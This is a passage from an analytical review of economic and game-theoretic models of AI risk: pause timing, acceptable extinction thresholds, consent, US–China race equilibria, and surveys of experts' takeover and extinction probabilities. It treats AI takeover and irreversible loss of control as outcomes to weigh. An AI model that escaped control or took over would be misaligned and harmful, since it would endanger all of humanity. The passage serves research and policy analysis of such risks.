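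Slowing down without learning anything therefore raises the total risk, because the world spends longer with each dangerous system and still takes every step. A pause stops the steps but leaves the current system running, so it lowers the total risk only if each month of research removes more later danger than a month of running the current system adds.

Gan's example uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with the same 75% and 40% used earlier to illustrate a government cap on risk. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start lowers this chance to 40%, which requires research to remove 8.3% of all later danger each month. The reduction to 40% is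 therefore an input to the model and is not independent evidence that a pause would work.

The example is more informative about timing. At the start of the 18 months, a month's pause removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, and just before the end, operating the system for one more month would carry a risk of more than 40%, even if it advanced no further. These results favour an early pause, whereas Bostrom prefers a late one. Bostrom's basic timing model includes no danger from the AI itself during the wait, while Gan's assumes that what researchers learn from early systems protects equally well against later ones. A late pause is attractive if researchers can study a powerful system in secure conditions, and an early one if lessons from weaker systems carry over.

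Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay, which matters if a rival is close behind. In the example, the last system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without safety research. Halving that risk takes at least 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and a rival would need 12 more to catch up. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

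One policy fulfills the promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety alone and then repeats its original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of what is available instead of half, and the rest can go to further safety research. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, with no services for the first two and a half years. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, as Gan points out, so a regulator could not yet know whether the policy would fulfill them.

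### Counting consumption

Growiec and Prettner measure the value of the future by how much humanity consumes. If AI never takes over, human decisions continue to limit production, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over, shares human goals and remains open to correction, consumption grows by 5% to 40% a year. Their main case uses 30%, in line with the historical growth of computing power.

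AI could also fail humanity in several ways. It might pursue a goal unrelated to human welfare, or a faulty measure of welfare that omits breathable air or includes a lethal drug. The side effects of rapid growth might build up until they became deadly, or the AI might stop working after people had come to depend on it. The calculations group these failures by whether extinction comes immediately, at a known later date, or at a random time, with a risk that rises with consumption.

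A benevolent planner adds up the well-being, or utility, of each year, discounted for time. The utility of consuming an amount *C* is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*),

or the logarithm of *C* when *θ* is 1. The number *θ* measures risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept at most these chances of immediate extinction:

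| Risk aversion *θ* | 5% growth with AI | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 20% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0009% | 0.0012% |

The main case, with *θ* at 1.5 and growth at 30%, gives an acceptable risk of 0.28%. The figure of 0.0028% in one sentence of the April 2026 revision is a slip, since the paper's table, concluding discussion and formula all give 0.28%. Risk aversion (*θ*) affects the result far more than growth does. Raising *θ* from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160 when growth is 30%, while raising growth from 5% to 30% when *θ* is 1.5 less than triples it.

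If utility is logarithmic, a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction. With 30% growth, the highest acceptable risk rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 88% at a rate of 0.2%, because most of the benefits of success come in the future. But a more patient planner is less willing to accept extinction that is certain but delayed. In the main case, the planner would accept it only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, and at a discount rate of 0.2%, only if it came more than 3,500 years after. If the yearly danger rises steadily with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the main case never chooses AI.

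### Why a ceiling on utility makes the planner cautious

When *θ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(*θ* − 1). At a *θ* of 1.5, the ceiling is 2 and each doubling of consumption closes only 29% of the remaining gap, so a planner already near the ceiling would be risking almost everything for little gain. At a *θ* of 1, there is no ceiling, and every doubling adds the same amount of utility. With 30% growth, consumption keeps doubling about every 2.3 years forever, which is why the planner will accept a 45% risk. At a *θ* of 0.7, utility grows so fast that the discounted total is infinite in some cases. In those cases, any chance of success outweighs a finite loss.

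A ceiling on utility produces extreme caution only if present life is already close to it. Growiec and Prettner's thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. That ratio would fit if consumption were measured in dollars a year and life had no value at one dollar a year. On this scale present utility is 1.99 out of a possible 2, so no amount of wealth could raise it by more than half a percent. The scale also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption.

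If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption, life has no value at a sixteenth of today's consumption, and present utility is 1.5 out of a maximum of 2. With everything else in the main case unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 16%, and the threshold for logarithmic utility rises from 45% to 59%. A ceiling on utility still makes the planner more cautious, but most of the gap between the two rows of the table comes from the consumption level at which utility is set to zero.

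The economist Charles Jones connects these calculations with Bostrom's. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a planner chooses how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, consumption stays at the level it has reached when the planner stops, and a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption (10% divided by 1%). Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, so the planner eventually stops. With logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached 33%. With a *θ* of 2, it happens after four and a half years, at a total risk of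 about 4%.

According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life add to the total even when each year has reached the ceiling and more consumption can't improve it. If success doubled life expectancy and changed nothing else, the break-even risk without discounting would be 50% at any value of *θ*. Growiec and Prettner's calculation omits this gain because it tracks the consumption of humanity as a whole, not how long each person lives. They accept that lower mortality would favour AI, but add that AI could also increase other dangers, for example by helping people design pathogens.

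In a second paper (2025), Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. The figures in the illustration suggest why the answer could be large. If each remaining year is worth six years' consumption, 40 years are worth 240, and removing a 1% chance of death is worth 2.4 years' consumption per person. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to turn a 10% chance of immediate extinction into a guaranteed success. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the figure is still 80%. The case for spending on safety is therefore much less sensitive to the starting point than the 0.28% threshold is. But it assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

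### Who gains, who loses and who decides

A planner who adds up everyone's gains may favour a gamble that many people would refuse for themselves. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that cannot buy the most valuable AI assets, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. A sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50%. The household's share of that total has a 70% chance of rising and a 30% chance of halving, which would leave the household 25% poorer. Development is efficient in the sense that the winners could compensate the losers, but nothing makes them do so. The household can block AI by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption, and it does so if it is very risk-averse (*θ* = 10). If it could buy the missing assets, it would let development go ahead.

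AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that the general result about blocking is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The numerical example includes a 5% chance that the leap causes extinction. Without that risk, the household would still give up as much as 1.2% of its consumption to block AI. At a *θ* of 4, which Chen uses for the paper's main share-price calculations, the household would accept AI. The example therefore shows that an uninsured household can rationally oppose a development that makes society richer, but only if it is extremely averse to losses.

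Compensation might remove the objection. In a more dramatic version, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the owners of AI would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even with more than a quarter of the proceeds wasted. But people would have to trust that they would receive the transfers, and transfers can't compensate anyone for extinction.

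*Full speed ahead!*, by Haggstrom, objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive, although many of them care about future generations, and that it measures well-being while largely ignoring what people want. Haggstrom expects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that most would find the question absurd. Haggstrom argues that going ahead on their behalf, on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests, would be paternalism with everyone's life at stake.

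Haggstrom's deepest objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. In a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Haggstrom argues that imposing such a risk requires informed consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring unanimous consent is too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, and instead proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

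The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation. With AI, a few company heads or political leaders might choose for everyone, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually tolerant of risk. This objection is about who may take the gamble, so a better estimate of life expectancy can't answer it.

A majority vote would not entirely solve the problem. A healthy majority could outvote the people with five years to live, and holding back would harm those people if superintelligence really could cure them. One could reply that exposing people to a new danger is morally different from failing to rescue them from an old one. Expected-value reasoning does not account for that difference, so anyone who accepts the distinction needs another rule in addition to the calculation, such as requiring consent.

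The 97% figure has a related problem. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model therefore assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to the certain death of 97% of people in exchange for long lives for the rest. Few people would accept the second option, and anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, since it would probably kill everyone.

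Bostrom's model shows when a launch would raise the life expectancy of people now alive, but he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. The model also assumes that one person could set the launch date, whereas a real pause might move development to less cooperative countries or become a permanent ban. Haggstrom still objects that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first when policymakers may take it literally.

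### Where the thresholds come from

The table lists the highest acceptable chance of extinction in each case. The 44% and 16% figures come from changing one assumption in the published models.

| Highest acceptable risk | Model | Assumptions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Bostrom, now or never | 1,400 years with AI against 40 without; no discounting; only people now alive count |
| 44% | The same | As above, with a 3% discount rate |
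| 33% | Bostrom, 60-year variant | AI adds only 20 years; no discounting |
| 19% | Bostrom, now or later | 1,400 years against 40; research removes 10% of the risk each year |
| Any below 100% | Growiec and Prettner, *θ* = 0.7 | 30% growth for ever; no ceiling on utility; 3% discount rate |
| 45% | The same, *θ* = 1 | As above, with logarithmic utility |
| 0.28% | The same, *θ* = 1.5 | Utility has a ceiling, and present life is within half a percent of it |
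| 16% | The same, *θ* = 1.5 | As above, but a year of life is worth six years' consumption |

Evidence could narrow the range of some of these assumptions quite soon. The value of a year of life relative to consumption can be estimated from what people pay for safety and the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, changing this value alone moves the threshold from 0.28% to 16%. Economic statistics will show whether AI brings growth anywhere near 30% a year. Surveys could test Haggstrom's guess about the risks people would accept for a much longer life. Medical trials could show whether treatments slow ageing, but no trial could confirm a life expectancy of 1,400 years in time to inform the decision.

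The productivity of safety research is harder to measure. Researchers can count how many faults a method removes from present systems, but the models require an estimate of how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe from systems that don't yet exist. The best length and timing of a pause depend on the size of that reduction.

Evidence about risk aversion has a similar limit. Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of *θ* are above 1, which would imply a ceiling on utility, but those estimates come from choices between ordinary levels of income. After 50 years of 30% growth, people would consume about three million times as much as today, and nobody has made a choice that shows how much they would value consuming that much.

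Evidence can only partly settle the discount rate. Economists can measure how impatient people are about their own lives, but whether a government should give less weight to a death because it comes later is a moral question. Depending on the answer, Bostrom's threshold can move from 97% to 44%.

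## Models of rival states deciding whether to race

The thresholds of Bostrom and of Growiec and Prettner assume a single decision-maker who can stop AI development. A government with a rival can't stop it alone, because the rival may go ahead, so the value of holding back depends on what the rival does.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, and China would then either lose control or gain overwhelming military superiority. A US government that considers loss of control and Chinese superiority equally bad should build, because 10% is less than 20%. If China would keep control of its AI, a US government that considers loss of control more than twice as bad as Chinese superiority should not build.

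The 20% depends on American policy, though, because China and the United States each choose partly according to what they expect the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such mutual dependence, is used to find stable outcomes, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

### When a state would stop if its rival did

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026, argues that the race fits this description only if the risk of doom is low. In its model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone gets either victory or doom, and if both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first.

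A state that trusts its rival to hold back therefore faces the same choice as a single decision-maker, with the same break-even probability of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, that probability is 10%. Below 10%, each side builds regardless of what the other does. Above 10%, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but still builds if the other builds. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and the sides need enough trust in each other to reach the better one, in which both hold back.

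How bad losing the race would be doesn't affect the 10%, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't building. It does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. With a 20% risk of doom, and defeat as bad as victory is good, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If defeat is four times as bad, the figure rises to 67%.

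Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division. In their model, racing is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*. Here *x* is the chance that a cautious country still beats one that accelerates, *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second, and *c* is the shared cost of the extra risk. In a repeated version, the countries choose again in each round until the technology arrives. Each can punish the other for cheating only if there is a next round, so cooperation is easier when the technology is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

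### Four regions

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for differences in strength between two states. The frontrunner leads the laggard by a capability gap Δ, and each state either races or pauses. The paper assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins.

A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the winner takes everything, and at *W* = 0 it makes no difference who wins. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, and *C* can be larger than 1. The last input, σ, is technological uncertainty. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so a high σ makes a lead less decisive.

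Racing gives a state a boost of *B* = 0.15/σ over a rival that pauses. Let *R* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The paper's four thresholds then reduce to two formulas. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *R* − 1.

If the rival races, it should pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *R* − 1.

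For two evenly matched states (*R* = 0.5) with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5. The first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and the second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86.

The thresholds differ so much because a state has less influence over the risk once its rival is racing. If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5% and the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%. Dividing the 19.5-point increase by the 12.3-point increase gives a threshold of 1.59. If the rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 12.3% even if the state pauses. Joining in raises it by only 2.7 points, to 15%, and raises the chance of a safe win by 24.3 points, from 18.2% to 42.5%. Pausing alone is then worthwhile only if *C* is above 8.86.

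Evenly matched states therefore both race if *C* is below 1.59. If it is between 1.59 and 8.86, they have a coordination problem, because each will pause only if it expects the other to. Above 8.86, both pause, whatever each expects the other to do.

A fourth situation arises when one state is well ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Both race if *C* is below 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.56. Between those values, only the laggard races, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway and prefers to be safe.

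Roussel and colleagues say that the pressure to race is greatest when the states are nearly level. A commentary from the research institute LawAI argues that the United States and China should race less if they are nearly level. The formulas are compatible with both views. With these inputs, an agreement to pause is stable at a lower *C* for level states (1.59) than for states with a gap of 0.2 (3.56), because neither is an underdog with a strong reason to cheat. But if level states do start racing, one of them will stop alone only at a much higher *C*.

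The next table changes one input at a time for evenly matched states.

| Case | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause, even without trust, if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 5% risk from racing | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 30% risk from racing | 0.58 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes states more willing to agree to a pause, but less willing to pause alone. The second effect comes from assuming that more dangerous shortcuts are also faster, so a state that accepts a 30% risk gets twice the boost of one that accepts 15%. If some dangerous shortcuts save little time, the last figure in the table is much too high.

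Other assumptions favour pausing. The model treats a pause as slow, perfectly safe development that still produces a winner, and unlike Bostrom's timing model, it counts no loss from the delay itself. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formulas one state always builds it, and a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict. The model also gives both states the same *C*, although they might not consider the same disaster equally bad.

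### A simulation that favours racing

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, expected a calculation to favour restraint and was surprised when it didn't. The simulation draws each input at random from a range, many thousands of times, and averages the results. Extinction is worth 0, and a safe outcome under an international consortium is worth 1. The averages of the other inputs are niplav's own judgements:

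| Who develops the AI | Value if safe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 0.95 | 10% |
| China, in a race | 0.80 | 20% |
| China, while the United States abstains | 0.85 | 15% |
| International consortium | 1.00 | 2% |

Racing has an expected value of 0.754, compared with 0.722 for abstaining. These inputs make extinction about equally likely under both policies, at roughly 15%. Racing scores higher because a safe outcome is worth slightly more on average after a race (0.88) than after a Chinese project without one (0.85). If American restraint lowered the Chinese project's extinction risk from 15% to 11%, the advantage of racing would disappear.

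The result also depends on who wins the race. In niplav's view, China is about a year behind, but the United States wins only about 53% of the simulated races because the simulation draws the two countries' completion dates independently. A commenter suggested linking the dates, and niplav agreed that this would be an improvement. Linking them would probably make racing look more favorable, since the leading country would win more often.

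The overall level of risk also matters. The simulation's risk figures are far below niplav's own estimate of about 55%. If a race carried a 55% risk whoever won, and the values of the safe outcomes stayed the same, abstaining would be better as long as it lowered the risk by about two percentage points.

In the simulation's third policy, the United States abstains while trying to persuade China to join the consortium. This is worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance. niplav tried only those two probabilities, which is why the post gives 20% as enough for this policy to beat racing. The same inputs put the break-even point at about 13%.

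Several commenters objected that supporters of a treaty don't have to abstain while they negotiate. The United States could propose a consortium and race only if China refused. In the simulation, failed talks would then do no harm, so any chance of success would make them worthwhile. Others pointed out that the calculation ignores how each country responds to the other. niplav regretted leaving this out but had no way to model it. The simulation therefore compares racing only with giving up the race, not with other ways of holding back.

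### If winning brings dominance

People who argue for racing usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument but reply that it makes a race extremely dangerous.

Racing could lead to war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because the project would need huge, visible facilities. If the rival instead steals the technology by spying, it can keep up, and the leader may never get the advantage it was racing for.

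Losing control of the AI also becomes more likely. Rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, so a decisive lead requires a very sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the new system. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

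Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game and that an agreement could work even if monitoring were far from perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If being left behind is worth −100 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to 93%. Weak monitoring is enough only if a mutual race would be nearly as bad as defeat, which depends heavily on how likely war and loss of control are.

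Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning the race would bring dominance. No single advance may be decisive, and a state might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals. Such a lead would be hard to keep while well-resourced states can sabotage AI projects or steal their models, and company security can't yet prevent such theft. Runaway progress from AI improving AI could create a large lead, but it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not dominate its rivals.

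This would lower *W* in the model from Roussel and colleagues' paper, which Dung co-wrote, and so make a pause easier to sustain. But *China won't win the AI race* notes that people who expect AI to bring only gradual economic and military gains may see even more reason to race. If they also expect little danger, *C* is low and both states race even when *W* is well below 1.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game by changing its payoffs as their argument proceeds. They lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1 and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. These numbers illustrate their conclusions and are not separate evidence for them. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that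 a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so. In July 2025 they judged that no such race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved freely between countries.

### Finding the right region

The models show which choices are stable once the inputs are known, but nobody has measured the most important inputs. If *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, two evenly matched states can be in any of the three situations, depending on where *C* falls between 1 and 10.

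Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. This is good evidence of growing concern, but people may be more concerned because they think a catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. The model holds that probability fixed at 15%. None of this evidence shows how much worse than defeat a government would consider a catastrophe, which is what *C* measures when *W* is 1.

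The capability gap is easier to observe but hard to convert into a value for Δ. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American computing power in late 2025 at about ten times China's. But Δ combines computing power with research progress and national wealth on a unitless scale, so a tenfold advantage in computing power could correspond to a Δ of 0.1 or 1.

The best policy differs between regions. Monitoring is most useful in a coordination problem, where each state wants to pause if it can be sure the other will too. When both states prefer to race regardless, monitoring only reveals the cheating, and an agreement would need penalties large enough to change that preference. When only the laggard wants to race, the frontrunner could offer it a share of the benefits. In the example with a gap of 0.2, if the laggard believed the offer and *W* fell from 1 to 0.7, the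 *C* at which it would pause would fall from 3.56 to 2.19.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage among the options open to the United States and China. In the model, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

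A government can choose some measures without knowing the region. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, for instance by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, so a government could adopt it without deciding how bad a catastrophe would be.

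## Surveys, forecasts and tests as evidence for the takeover probability

Models of an AI race use the takeover probability *p* as an input, so modellers have to choose a value for it. Roussel and colleagues explain their choice of 15% in a footnote, citing a median forecast of about 5% for human extinction and an older survey estimate of 31% for the combined risk of bad and extremely bad outcomes. They also cite answers from over 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% thought a disaster on this scale at least 10% likely. But 38% and 51% are shares of respondents, not probabilities of disaster, and a bad outcome need not involve a takeover. The 15% is therefore the modellers' own judgement, although their results depend on it.

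### What researchers and forecasters have answered

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 2,700 researchers, using several versions of a question about extinction. The most general version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

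The wording affected the answers. When AI Impacts limited the question to the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites as an estimate of extinction risk alone. When the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10%, even though the outcome can't be more likely from that one cause than from all causes combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but a twofold difference between wordings is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure. The 38% comes from another question, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes was conditional on the development of AI that outperforms humans at every task.

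The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of late 2022 involved fewer people and much more effort. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections) spent months making estimates and trying to persuade each other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

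The tournament and the 2023 survey are dated, since they came before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Newer panels disagree even more. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's estimates for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

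In July 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published the views of 272 experts on catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that, if business continues on its current path, the experts put the chance of such harm at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from cyberattacks and weapons. The 21.5% figure is about 70 times the institute's figure for 2030.

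Part of the gap may come from the meaning of "catastrophe". In the July study, it covered anything that harms humanity or causes a million deaths, according to IBTimes' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026). The experts gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from false information, which suggests many were thinking of something much milder than a takeover.

The choice of respondents can matter just as much. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the people who chose to attend. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded", which brings the question closer to one about going ahead, and AI had advanced considerably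 since 2023. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

AI models give much more uniform answers than people do. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers largely reflect what humans have written. Adding the models' answers to the human surveys would therefore count many of the same opinions twice.

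### Personal estimates from autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, responded by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

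*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Of the three statements, Christiano's is about the event closest to a takeover.

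Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher at the University of Louisville, gives the highest estimate, a 99.9% chance of extinction from AI within a century (IBTimes UK, *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns*, 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Journalists and researchers often change the event or the date when they repeat such figures. Shendruk quotes Hubinger exactly but then describes the quote as a forecast for 2030, which cuts the period by more than half. Dario Amodei has given a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". The Forecasting Research Institute, in its announcement, gives his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

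One person may also hold two figures for different purposes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, but also that the real risk was more than 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes both statements. By August 2026 Hinton was publicly giving a figure of 10–20% and warning that anyone who gives such a number is reporting a gut feeling.

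The main estimates answer different questions:

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Policy specified | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
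| MIT and Queensland's experts, 2026 | Catastrophic harm | 2030 | Current path | Up to 21.5% per type of risk |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | None | Above 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | None | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | About 2029 | No regulation or slowdown | 70% |

None of these figures is the probability of a takeover if the world goes ahead. Converting a probability of extinction into a probability of takeover requires another guess. If a takeover leads to extinction one time in four, as Redwood Research very tentatively estimates, and AI causes extinction in no other way, the probability of takeover is four times the probability of extinction. The tournament medians become 12% and 1.5%, and Hubinger's figure becomes more than 40%. Irving's becomes 200%, which is impossible, so anyone who shares Irving's estimate must think that takeover leads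 to extinction much more often than one time in four, or that AI could kill everyone without taking over.

### Estimates for each policy

People who answer a question like AI Impacts' have to guess what governments and companies will do. Suppose one researcher thinks a worldwide slowdown is 60% likely, and that the chance of takeover is 5% with it and 30% without it. Their answer is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. A second researcher gives the same answer because they think the chance is 15% whatever anyone does. By the risk-difference test, the first researcher should favour a slowdown unless its drawbacks outweigh a quarter of the difference in value between takeover and success, while the second has no reason to favour one.

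A low estimate may depend on the same precautions that people use it to argue against. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates this with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect them. The reader adds that AI has no natural "no precautions" baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, and concludes that probabilities are useless here. That conclusion is too strong, because we can compare two policies without such a baseline if we describe each one clearly and estimate the probability of takeover under each.

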